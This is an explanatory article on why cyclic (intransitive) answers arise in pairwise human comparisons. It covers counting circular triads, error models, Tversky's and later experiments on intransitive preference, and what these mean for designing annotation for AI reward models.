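# Cycles in Pairwise Human Comparisons: Causes, Ranking Software, Presentation Order and Labelling Interfaces

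## What is a cycle, and why does asking about every pair produce them?

A pairwise comparison is a judgement in which a person sees two items and says which is better on a stated criterion. Examiners compare essays this way, tasters compare wines, and annotators (people who label or compare items for a dataset or an evaluation) compare chatbots' answers. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, traces the method to the thirteenth century, when Ramon Llull proposed that voters should judge candidates two at a time. Condorcet rediscovered the idea in the eighteenth century, and the psychologist L. L. Thurstone made it a measurement technique in the early twentieth. People who use the method usually want a ranking, but sometimes the answers do not allow one.

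Suppose an annotator compares three summaries of a news article, A, B and C, two at a time and chooses the clearer one in each pair. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each answer may be sensible by itself, but each of the six possible rankings of the summaries contradicts at least one of her answers.

| Ranking, best first | Answers it contradicts |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A |
| B, C, A | A over B |
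| C, A, B | B over C |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C |

Three of the rankings each contradict only one of the annotator's answers, and the answers give no reason to prefer one of these three. Anyone who has to publish a ranking must therefore overrule at least one answer, and needs some other reason for choosing which.

A total ordering ranks every item above or below every other, without contradiction. Judgements are transitive when an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C always prefers A to C as well. The annotator's answers are not transitive because they form a cycle, a chain of preferences that returns to its start. This cycle has only three items, which makes it a circular triad, the smallest contradiction possible. In *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995)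 count eight possible results for three pairs with two possible answers each, of which six are rankings and two are circular triads, one for each direction round the loop.

Longer cycles exist too, but anyone who has asked about every pair can ignore them and look only at triples. Take a cycle of four, A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. The annotator has also compared A with C. If she preferred C, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If she preferred A, then A, C and D do. The same shortcut breaks up a cycle of any length, so a complete set of answers is transitive exactly when it contains no circular triad, as Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, point out. ("Tournament" is the mathematicians' word for a complete set of pairwise results, borrowed from sport.)

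### Why AI developers ask for pairs

Much of the current interest in these contradictions comes from AI, where developers use human preferences to train reward models. A reward model scores a system's outputs, and developers use the scores to train the system or to select among its outputs. They collect preferences as comparisons largely because people find comparisons easy. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good answer, and Kułakowski similarly notes that comparing two alternatives is easier than judging a whole list.

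Annotators could instead score each output out of five. These ratings show how much better one output is than another, but they are hard to calibrate, according to *Conclusion*, the last chapter of Stanford's textbook on machine learning from human preferences. One annotator's four may be another's three. Lambert says the common practice is to train on relative judgements and keep ratings as supplementary data. Some annotators have used an eight-point scale to show how strongly they prefer one answer to the other, but the developers still reduced each judgement to a simple choice between the two before training the reward model.

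An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the annotator has to favour one item in each pair. Such judgements are called strict, while weak judgements also allow ties. An annotator making strict judgements may still see no difference between two items, and then she has to choose at random. If she sees no difference among three items, her three random choices form a circular triad a quarter of the time.

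### Counting the contradictions

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed to measure a judge's consistency by counting circular triads. Nobody has to inspect the triples one by one to do this. It is enough to know how many comparisons each item won:

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum over all items of w(w − 1)/2

Here n is the number of items, w is one item's number of wins, and the first term is the number of triples. Kułakowski gives the proof. Every transitive triple contains exactly one item that beat both of the others. An item with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of items it beat. Summing these counts over all items therefore counts each transitive triple once, and the remaining triples are circular.

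The formula also gives the maximum number of circular triads. The total number of wins is fixed at one per question, so the sum that the formula subtracts is smallest, and the number of circular triads largest, when the items share the wins as evenly as possible. If n is odd, every item can win exactly half of its comparisons, and the maximum is (n³ − n)/24. If n is even, each item takes part in an odd number of comparisons and cannot win exactly half, so the maximum is slightly lower, (n³ − 4n)/24. Kendall and Babington Smith defined the coefficient of consistency as one minus the ratio of the number of circular triads to this maximum. It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many circular triads as the number of items allows.

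Suppose five items have the true order A, B, C, D, E, and an annotator answers nine of the ten questions correctly but puts E over A. The wins, from A to E, are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The sum of w(w − 1)/2 over the items is 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7. There are 10 triples, so 10 − 7 = 3 triads are circular. The maximum for five items is 5, which gives a coefficient of 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

One wrong answer in ten creates three circular triads here because A and E are at opposite ends of the order. B, C and D each lie between them, and each forms a loop with the wrong answer. For example, A is ranked over B and B over E, but the wrong answer puts E over A. In general, one reversed answer between items k places apart creates k − 1 circular triads.

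For neighbours, k is 1, and the number of triads is zero. If the annotator had made her one mistake by putting D over C, the wins would have been 4, 3, 1, 2 and 0, the sum would have been 10, and the coefficient would have been a perfect 1. Her answers would fit a total ordering, but not the true one. An annotator who misread the instructions and answered all ten questions backwards would also score 1. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, a study of language models as judges, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that shuffles the items at random and then answers every question according to the shuffled order. Its answers are always consistent but carry no information about the items. The coefficient is convenient because it requires no answer key, but for the same reason it cannot show that the answers are right.

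The count requires strict judgements, with no ties. Kułakowski treats a triple as inconsistent if a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C, among other mixed cases. With four items, strict answers can produce at most two circular triads, but answers with ties can make all four triples inconsistent. Dividing by the 1940 maximum would then give a meaningless coefficient, so Kułakowski works out a separate maximum for data with ties.

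### What random mistakes do

A person's choices can form a cycle for psychological reasons, for instance because she attends to different qualities in different pairs. But even an annotator with a definite order in mind will produce cycles if she occasionally makes a mistake.

Maas and colleagues write that it is usually assumed that each pair has a fixed true choice, that the observed answer matches it with some fixed probability above one half, and that errors on different pairs are independent. In the simplest version, every pair has the same probability of error, p. If three items have the true order A, B, C, the answers can form a cycle in two ways.

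- She gets A over B and B over C right and wrongly puts C over A. The probability is (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p.
- She gets both neighbouring pairs wrong, putting B over A and C over B, and correctly puts A over C. The probability is p × p × (1 − p).

The sum is p(1 − p) × [(1 − p) + p]. The bracket equals 1, so a triple is cyclic with probability p(1 − p). Other mistakes don't produce a cycle. One wrong answer about neighbours gives a different ranking, and three wrong answers reverse the true ranking.

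With ten items there are 45 questions and 120 triples. If the annotator answers each question wrongly with probability p = 0.2, each triple is cyclic with probability p(1 − p) = 0.16, and the expected number of circular triads is 120 × 0.16 = 19.2. About nine mistakes therefore produce about nineteen circular triads. The maximum for ten items is 40, so her coefficient will be near 0.52. If she guesses at random, p is 0.5 and the expected number rises to 30, a quarter of the triples. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya obtain the same mean, the number of triples times p(1 − p), in a model where the better item always wins with one fixed probability.

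Cycles become common as items are added because the number of triples grows much faster than the number of questions. Each answer belongs to n − 2 triples, which is one triple when there are three items and eight when there are ten. The number of possible sets of answers also grows faster than the number of rankings. Three questions about three items have eight possible sets of answers, of which six are transitive. Ten questions about five items have 1,024, of which 120 are transitive. For ten items, only about one set in 9.7 million is transitive, so somebody who answers all 45 questions at random will almost certainly produce a cycle.

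The expected coefficient depends on the number of items as well, even if the annotator is exactly as careful as before:

| Items | Questions | Triples | Most circular triads possible | Expected coefficient, 20% errors | Expected coefficient, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 40 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 1,120 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
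| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 41,650 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Pokharel and colleagues show that if a constant share r of all triples is cyclic, the coefficient falls towards 1 − 4r as items are added. For an error rate of 20%, this limit is 0.36. Guessing thus yields a coefficient of 0.5 with five items, but with thirty items the same value is a sign of real discrimination. The coefficient therefore means little without the number of items or the value that guessing would give. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences among AI-generated designs, for example, tests whether cycles in the majority's choices are rarer or more frequent than random raters would produce.

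In an example from Kendall and Babington Smith's paper, a dog chose between six foods in pairs. The data appear as the worked example in *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, the manual page for an R function that computes the coefficient. Meat and chocolate won four comparisons each, biscuit, pear and cheese won two each, and apple won one. The formula gives 20 − 15 = 5 circular triads out of a possible 8, and a coefficient of 0.375, which a comment in the example code calls "moderate consistency". But six items have 20 triples, and a quarter of them would be circular on average if the dog chose at random, which is also 5. The dog's choices look more consistent when the triads are examined individually, because four of the five include apple's only win, which was over meat.

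### Mistakes gather on close pairs

People make more errors when the items in a pair are similar, so assuming a uniform error rate is convenient but wrong. A teacher will confuse the fourth-best essay in a class with the fifth more often than the best with the worst. Lambert recalls ChatGPT offering him two answers so close in content that his choice between them was almost bound to be noisy. Researchers suspected long ago that this closeness was linked to cycles. *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments*, a study built on three questionnaires of 190 pairs each, took up an earlier hypothesis that intransitive answers depend on the psychological or physical distance between the items.

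The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to account for the distance between items. It gives each item i a single score s(i) and sets the probability that i beats j at 1/(1 + e^(−(s(i) − s(j)))), which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equivalently, if each item has a strength π(i) = e^(s(i)), the probability is π(i)/(π(i) + π(j)). Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess players in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

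If three items sit at equal distances on this scale and the annotator judges neighbours correctly 80% of the time, her odds of being right are 4 to 1 for each neighbouring pair. The odds multiply to 16 to 1 for the outer pair, so she gets that pair wrong only once in 17 tries. A cycle forms in one direction if she gets only the outer pair wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/17, or about 3.8%. It forms in the opposite direction if she gets only the two neighbouring pairs wrong, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 16/17, also about 3.8%. Hamilton and colleagues show that both directions of any cycle are equally likely under the Bradley-Terry model. The total probability of a cycle is about 7.5%, less than half of the 16% that a uniform error rate of 20% implies.

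Part of that drop occurs because the annotator makes fewer errors in total, now that the outer pair is easy. A fairer comparison keeps the number of errors constant and changes only which pairs they fall on. Suppose ten items are equally spaced, at a distance that still gives the annotator nine mistakes in 45 questions on average. She now gets neighbours right only about 61% of the time and the two extremes about 98% of the time. The expected number of circular triads is about 12, against 19.2 before, and the coefficient rises from 0.52 to about 0.70. Errors between neighbours produce few cycles, as the five-item example showed, so the p(1 − p) rule overstates the number of contradictions that a realistic annotator with a given error rate will produce. Using that rule to convert a count of cycles into an error rate therefore understates her mistakes.

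Pokharel and colleagues prove that if the spacing in the equally spaced model stays fixed as items are added, the expected number of circular triads grows only in proportion to n, because nearly all of them involve items close together in rank. The total number of triples grows with the cube of n, so the coefficient climbs towards 1. Equal spacing is a strong assumption, however, and how often people's labels contain cycles has to be measured. In the same study, three small language models judged which households should get housing first and which emergency patients were most urgent. Their share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew, instead of falling as the equally spaced model predicts.

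### Asking fewer questions

All-pairs labelling, which means asking about every possible pair, takes n(n − 1)/2 questions for n items, which soon becomes burdensome as n grows. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (Bobák, Čmolík and Čadík, 2024) studied where people prefer to see a town's name relative to its dot on a map. Eight positions make 28 pairs, so one complete pass over the study's thirty map areas required 840 comparisons. To limit fatigue, the researchers gave each participant only three areas, or 84 comparisons. Because each participant had seen all 28 pairs for an area, the researchers could compute a coefficient of consistency for each person and use it to judge that person's reliability.

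An alternative to asking about every pair is to ask only n − 1 questions, the fewest that can connect all the items. For ten items, that means nine questions instead of 45, such as A against B, B against C, and so on to I against J. The nine answers can never contradict each other, because each new item is compared with only one item already in the ranking and can always be placed above or below it. The careless annotator who would have produced nineteen circular triads in the full set now produces none, but she is no more consistent, because she was never asked the questions that could complete a loop.

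Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove a version of this for comparisons that record a margin, such as the points difference in a basketball game. If the compared pairs form a tree, a network that connects the items without any closed loop, their test statistic is exactly zero whatever the results, and no cyclic pattern can be detected. More data on the same pairs would not help. A thousand annotators answering the same nine questions might disagree often, but the majority answers would still fit a ranking.

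Nine answers also may not determine a single ranking. If the annotator prefers A to B and also C to B, the chain leaves A and C unordered. Sorting programs deal with this by choosing each question based on earlier answers and inferring the rest. They need fewer questions because they assume that preferences are transitive, which is in doubt here.

Many designs fall between nine questions and 45. David's *The Structure of Cyclic Paired-Comparison Designs* quotes Kendall's two minimum requirements for a partial set of comparisons: every item should appear equally often, and no split of the items into two groups should leave the groups without a comparison between them. ("Cyclic" in the title refers to the pattern of questions, not to contradictory answers.) A chain fails the first requirement because its end items appear once and the others twice. Adding a comparison of J with A closes the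 chain into a ring and satisfies both requirements. The ring is nearly worthless as a consistency check, though, because its ten answers contradict each other only if they all point the same way round, which happens with random guesses on average twice in 1,024 attempts.

Choosing pairs at random works better, but it loses complete triples faster than it loses questions, and a circular triad is detectable only if the annotator has answered all three of its questions. If each pair has a 40% chance of inclusion, as in the larger runs by Pokharel and colleagues, the chance that all three pairs in a triple are included is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. Ten items would then give 18 questions and about eight complete triples on average. Of the 19.2 circular triads expected in the full set at a uniform error rate of 20%, only about one would be detectable. The share of cyclic triples among the complete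 ones is still an unbiased estimate of the share in the full set. This estimate is very rough with eight triples, but it becomes useful with hundreds of items because there are many more complete triples.

Maas and colleagues, who developed their method while helping to choose treatments for cancer of the larynx, say that pairwise comparison has an advantage over direct ranking because it can reveal genuine contradictions. A patient who ranks three treatments directly cannot record that she would choose the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first.

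## Why does one person's set of choices form a cycle?

The patient with circular preferences may not have made a mistake. People can form a cycle through slips, but they can also form one by carefully following a sensible rule, in which case they will form it again when asked again. Psychologists have argued since 1969 about how often this happens.

### Differences too small to notice

Suppose an annotator compares three summaries. A has three factual errors in 100 words, B has two in 150 words, and C has one in 200 words. She prefers the summary with fewer errors, but she notices a difference only when it is at least two errors. When she notices no difference, she picks the shorter summary. She therefore picks A over B and B over C because the first of each pair is shorter, but she picks C over A because it has two fewer errors. Her choices form a cycle even though she followed the same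 rule each time.

R. Duncan Luce described this kind of threshold in 1956 and called the resulting structure a semiorder. Each item has a place on a scale, and a person prefers one item to another only if the gap between them is large enough to notice. Small gaps can add up to a noticeable one, so a person can see no difference between A and B, or between B and C, and still prefer C to A.

A threshold alone does not produce a cycle if the annotator may declare ties, because if x is noticeably better than y, and y is noticeably better than z, then x is ahead of z by more than two thresholds. Cycles can arise when she has to pick a winner in every pair. Guessing on the two close pairs produces a cycle a quarter of the time, while deciding them by a second attribute, such as length, produces one every time.

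Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gives the example of a man buying a car. The plain model costs $2,089. Power steering brings the price to $2,167, which seems a negligible increase. He then adds a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, and goes on like this until the car costs $2,593. He may then prefer the plain model, because he would never pay $504 for the extras together.

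Tversky called the rule behind such choices a lexicographic semiorder. The person compares the options on the most important attribute first and moves on to the next only if the difference falls below the threshold. This is reasonable when the most important attribute is hard to measure. For example, an employer who knows that IQ scores are unreliable may ignore a gap of less than three points and hire the more experienced candidate.

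### Winning on more attributes

Cycles can also arise without any threshold. Suppose the annotator scores three answers on accuracy, clarity and tone:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In each pair, the rater chooses the answer that wins on more attributes. A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on clarity and tone. The deciding attributes change from pair to pair, so her choices form a cycle. She also ignores the size of each win. A is one point ahead of B on both accuracy and clarity but two points behind on tone. If she had added up the scores, all three answers would have tied at 6 points.

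Tversky worked out when this sort of comparison is safe. A person who gives each item an overall value and then compares the values cannot produce a cycle, because numbers have an order. The alternative is to compare the items attribute by attribute and add up the advantages and disadvantages. In what Tversky called the additive difference model, she prefers x to y if

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … > 0

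Here u₁(x) is the value she puts on x's first attribute, and the function φ₁ determines how much a difference on that attribute counts. If every φ multiplies the difference by a fixed weight, the rule gives the same answers as comparing overall values. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this is the only case in which cycles are impossible. With two attributes, cycles are impossible only if the two functions are identical apart from a change of units. With one attribute, no cycle can arise.

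The scores in the table show what happens otherwise. Suppose each difference counts as its square root, which reduces the relative weight of large differences. A gains 1 + 1 over B and loses about 1.4, so A beats B. Likewise, B beats C and C beats A, which is the cycle the annotator produced before. If each difference counts as its square instead, A gains 1 + 1 and loses 4, so B beats A. Likewise, C beats B and A beats C, so the cycle runs in the opposite direction. In both cases she considers every attribute of every pair, so a cycle doesn't prove that she overlooked something.

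Tversky thought the way options are presented would influence which method people use. He argued that voters will tend to form an overall opinion of each candidate if they hear each one present a whole programme, but will tend to compare candidates point by point if they hear them answer the same question in turn. Showing two chatbot answers side by side probably encourages the point-by-point method.

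### A criterion that changes

An annotator can form a cycle even if she has a consistent ranking in mind at every moment, because that ranking can change between comparisons. Suppose she starts by judging three answers on accuracy, which ranks them A, B, C. She prefers A to B and B to C. By then she has read a lot of muddled prose and cares more about clarity, which ranks them C, A, B. She therefore prefers C to A, which completes the cycle.

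*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who regularly offers his supervisor a choice between two places to meet. Over 30 offers of each pair, she chooses the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She always picks the place closer to where she has just been teaching, and she teaches in three different buildings, but the student begins to doubt her rationality. The annotator would produce the same proportions if she judged a third of the time on accuracy, a third on clarity and a third on tone, since each answer in the cycle beats the next on two of the three.

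If she picks one of the three criteria at random for each question, her answers to the three pairs form the cycle A, B, C with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27, and the reverse cycle with probability 1/27. The total probability of a cycle is therefore 1/3, compared with 1/4 if she guesses. An annotator who bases every answer on a coherent ranking can thus look less consistent than one who guesses.

### Tversky's gambles

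Tversky listed seven earlier experiments on preferences, none of which had found significant evidence of cycles. He thought this was partly because nobody had chosen the items with a theory of cycles in mind. His own aim was to find out whether he could produce reliable cycles at all, and he left open whether preferences are transitive in general. He used five gambles, each of which paid a sum of money or nothing:

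| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble had its own card, which gave the payoff in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Participants could therefore compare payoffs exactly but chances only by eye. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the higher payoff, but to notice the larger difference between a and e and choose the better chance. Anyone who does both has made choices that form a cycle among the gambles from a to e.

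In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates judged the four neighbouring pairs and the pair a and e three times each. Only the eight who preferred the higher payoff in at least three of the neighbouring pairs and also preferred e to a took part in the main experiment. They judged all ten pairs four times in each of five weekly sessions, so each student gave 20 answers per pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that the students would not remember their earlier answers, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

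With 20 answers per pair, Tversky could define a preference as a choice that someone makes more than half the time. The matching version of transitivity is called weak stochastic transitivity. If P(x,y) is the probability of choosing x over y, it requires that

if P(x,y) ≥ 1/2 and P(y,z) ≥ 1/2, then P(x,z) ≥ 1/2.

Any model in which the higher-scoring item wins more than half the time, such as the Bradley-Terry model, satisfies this condition. The ordinary inconsistency these models allow therefore cannot explain a violation.

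Six of Tversky's eight participants violated transitivity, all in the direction he had predicted, and by his test the violation was statistically significant for five. One participant chose gamble a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another said he chose by payoff when the gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart. Asked whether this could make him contradict himself, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

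Tversky's second experiment was closer to an annotator's work. He asked 36 students which of two applicants a college should admit, based on percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told them that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen students chose by ability when the gap in ability was large and by the other two scores when it was small. For these fifteen, he constructed new applicants with gaps matched to the threshold each student seemed to use. In the new test, 30.7% of triples were cyclic, compared with an expected 19.9% under weak stochastic transitivity and 30.2% under the lexicographic semiorder. None of the students had noticed that their choices formed cycles. Some flatly denied it and asked to see the records, and one said "I must have made a mistake somewhere" when he saw his own cycles.

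The screening was a reasonable way to find out whether particular people have stable cycles, but it makes the experiments poor evidence of how common such people are. The results also depended heavily on the spacing of the items. When Tversky ran the preliminary test on 36 new students, 13 met his criterion with the original gambles, compared with 6 when he doubled the steps in probability and 8 when he reduced the steps in payoff. He acknowledged that he had designed the items to exploit a shortcut that may work very well in other situations.

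### Can a changeable person explain the data?

The supervisor in the story violates weak stochastic transitivity although she is never irrational. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that the condition is the wrong test because it is based only on majorities. Condorcet showed that voters who each have a ranking can produce a circular majority, and one person's answers at different times can do the same.

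They ask instead whether a person's choices could have come from any mixture of rankings. Take the three statements "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x". A ranking can agree with at most two of them. However often a person switches between rankings, then, the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 2:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) + P(z,x) ≤ 2

When the person must choose, P(z,x) equals 1 − P(x,z), so this is the same as P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1, known as the triangle inequality. Conversely, with forced choices and at most five items, if the probabilities satisfy the inequality for every triple, some mixture of rankings produces them.

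A person can pass either test and fail the other. The first supervisor's three probabilities are 2/3 each, so they add up to exactly 2 and a mixture of rankings could have produced them, even though her majorities form a cycle. A second supervisor in the story chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and C over A 30%. His majorities rank A first, B second and C third, so he satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. But his probabilities add up to 2.1, so no mixture of rankings could have produced them.

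Tversky's data look much less striking by this standard. The participant who chose a over e only 15% of the time chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time, so the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which exceeds the limit of 1. This is the largest violation in the data, and with 20 answers per pair it could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Six of the eight participants exceeded the limit somewhere, but only one did so significantly. Iverson and Falmagne had also shown in 1985 that Tversky's original significance test was faulty. After their correction, only one of the eight participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

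Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 pooled datasets from other studies. Twelve fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, and four is no more than a 5% false-alarm rate would produce. They gave these results little weight because participants in some of the studies could review and change their earlier answers.

Their own experiment had 18 unscreened students judge each pair of gambles 20 times. One set of gambles was Tversky's at 2007 prices, another had equal expected values, and the third had prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Of the 54 sets of answers (18 students and three kinds of gamble), only two violated the triangle inequality significantly, and both came from the same student. The number of cycles predicted these violations poorly. One student's answers to the updated Tversky gambles contained 42 cyclic triples out of 200, not far below the number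 expected from guessing, but a mixture of rankings fitted them perfectly.

A good fit of this kind shows only that transitive rankings could have produced the answers, because the model lets a person hold any of the 120 possible rankings of five gambles and switch to another at every question.

### Lotteries built to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, tried again with options more likely to produce cycles, based on a paradox that Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula published in 1959. Suppose investment A returns $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, B always returns $3 million, and C returns $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A does better than B with probability 2/3, and B does better than C with probability 2/3, but C does better than A with probability 5/9. A manager who always picks the investment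 that will probably do better would therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Like the annotator who counted wins on accuracy, clarity and tone, this manager ignores the size of each win.

The experiment used 11 triples of lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes. In one triple, X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. One hundred students at the University of Warwick answered the 33 pairwise questions, ranked the three lotteries in each triple, did an unrelated task, and then repeated the questions and rankings. Each student received real money according to one randomly drawn choice.

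In the triple above, 119 of 200 sets of answers were cyclic. The average over ten triples was 26.5%, while an eleventh, of a more conventional design, produced only 6%. The 26.5% average proves little by itself, because guessing would give about the same. Repetition is much stronger evidence. With 100 students and ten triples, there were 1,000 opportunities to give the same three answers in both rounds. Guessing would have produced about 125 repeats, about 31 of them cycles. The students produced 366 repeats, 117 of them cycles. The half of the group who changed their answers least also produced more cycles, an average of 6.2 out of a possible 20 against 4.6 for the others. If carelessness had caused the cycles, the more consistent half should have produced fewer.

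The rankings are also evidence against changeable but transitive preferences. If a person draws every answer from the same mixture of rankings, a lottery cannot come first among three more often than it beats either of the others in a direct comparison. In the triple above, the safe £10 won 35.5% of its direct comparisons with Z but came first in 48.5% of the rankings. The students' preference between these two lotteries apparently depended on whether they could see the third.

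However, most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. Someone who always picks the probable winner takes X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. In the most common cycle, students took Y (the safe £10) over X, Z (the chance of £27) over Y, and X over Z.

### Separating preferences from errors

In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) accepted the data but objected that some of the tests pooled the answers of people who might have had different rankings, and did not allow for some questions being harder than others. His model gives each person one true pattern of preferences for the three pairs, which may be a ranking or a cycle and stays the same in both rounds. Each question has its own error rate, e. A person's two answers to the same question then differ only if exactly one of them is an error, which happens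 with probability 2e(1 − e). If people contradict themselves 18% of the time on a question, its error rate is 0.1. This estimate uses only the repeated answers and does not assume that anybody's preferences are transitive.

Once the error rates are known, we can calculate how often slips would produce the same cycle twice. A person whose true ranking is one wrong answer away from a cycle, and who has a 10% chance of error on each question, would show that cycle in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%, of rounds. She would show it in two rounds running only 0.7% of the time. In the triple with the £27 prize, 26 of the 100 students gave the same cycle twice.

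Birnbaum found convincing evidence of true cycles in three of the 11 triples, where he estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of the students had them. All three cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one the probable-winner theory predicts. Over all 11 triples, an estimated 18% of students on average had cycles in that direction, and a purely transitive version of the model failed in eight triples. He thought the direction fitted regret theory better. In this theory, people choose partly to avoid regretting what they missed, and a large missed prize counts disproportionately. The squared differences in the earlier example also gave large differences extra weight and reversed the cycle.

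The 51% is the least reliable of these estimates because the model fitted that triple badly, though it fitted the other two well. The model assumes that nobody's preferences change, but between the two rounds 33 students abandoned the most common cycle and only 13 switched to it. The ranking task between the rounds may have influenced them.

### What later work added

David Butler replied to Birnbaum in 2020, and the two agreed that the lotteries had produced systematic cycles and deserved further study. But each student had answered every question only twice, too few times to tell whether a few people cycle steadily or many people cycle now and then. So Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, asked 22 people each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Most people's data were consistent with transitivity, but seven of the 22 showed significant evidence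 of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence that their true preferences had changed during the study. Both explanations for Tversky's results therefore apply to some people, and both may apply to the same person.

In the same paper, Birnbaum argues that the triangle inequality can mislead in either direction. The second supervisor, with his 90%, 90% and 30%, failed the test, but he could have a single fixed ranking, A, B, C, and make mistakes on 10% of the first two kinds of question and 30% of the last. A person could also pass both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity with preferences that are circular two thirds of the time. This would happen if her preferences formed a cycle in one direction for a third of the time, a cycle in the opposite direction for another third, and the ranking A, B, C for the rest.

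Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's gambles and four replications, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues. With newer methods, three of Tversky's eight participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, up from one in the 1985 correction. Across all five studies, models with cyclic majorities had strong support for 41 of 116 participants, or 35%. The true share may be higher, because the 116 include 26 people who left two of the studies after screening and whose data are unavailable. For 26 participants, the best-supported model also violated the triangle inequality, which switching between rankings cannot explain. Even in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, 4 of the 18 students had cyclic majorities according to the best model, though most of the four still satisfied the triangle inequality.

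In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues could also predict from one set of a person's choices whether another set would be cyclic. They predicted cycles for 29 people, and the choices of 20 of them strongly supported a cyclic model. The same was true of 5 of the 31 people for whom they did not predict cycles, a difference that random variation would not produce.

Tversky's cycles have held up better than his explanation of them. A model in which people weigh the difference in chances against the difference in payoffs did better for 31 of the 41 participants, and a threshold model did better for only 4. Birnbaum (2010) had already found that few people's choices between gambles fitted any lexicographic semiorder. Most people whose choices form cycles seem to use all the information and to weigh large and small differences unequally, as in the general model that Tversky had also proposed.

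The evidence now favours the view that a substantial minority of people have stable cycles with items that tend to produce them. Nearly all of it comes from gambles with two or three simple features, whose values researchers spaced to produce cycles. Comparing the college applicants was the task closest to labelling, and the students judged each of those pairs only three times.

### Asking the same question again

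A single circular triad in an annotator's answers could come from a slip, a change of criterion or a stable rule, and the three answers alone cannot show which. Repeating the questions can, because a stable cycle returns while slips change from one repetition to the next. An annotator whose criterion drifts will tend to agree with herself within a session but not a week later, which is why Birnbaum asked each question twice per session as well as across many sessions.

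Repeating each question and keeping only the majority answer reduces cycles caused by slips, but it can increase cycles when an annotator switches criteria. For an annotator with a 20% error rate, keeping the majority of five answers cuts the share of cyclic triples from 16% to about 5.5%. For the annotator who switches at random between accuracy, clarity and tone, it raises the chance of a cycle from a third to about half. A project that repeats its questions should therefore keep each round of answers together and analyse the whole pattern, as in Birnbaum's model.

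Adding more items is no substitute for repeating questions. Tversky, following his colleague H. William Morrison, pointed out that with many items, even the most circular answers possible look like guessing. With 100 items, at most 25.8% of triples can be cyclic, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. Tversky recommended many repetitions of a few well-chosen items. A labelling project could start with one triple and ask each annotator about its three pairs twice in each of two sessions, for a total of 12 questions.

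Most labelling projects ask an annotator about each pair only once, so they cannot use repeated answers to separate errors from preferences. Repeating pairs is also harder with text, because people remember a striking chatbot answer better than a disc with a black sector. An annotator who remembers her first choice may repeat it to be consistent, which makes her error rate look too low. Tversky hid his repeated pairs among other gambles, and his participants could not say for certain whether any pair had come up twice. Repetition also does not reveal errors that an annotator makes every time because she misunderstands the instructions.

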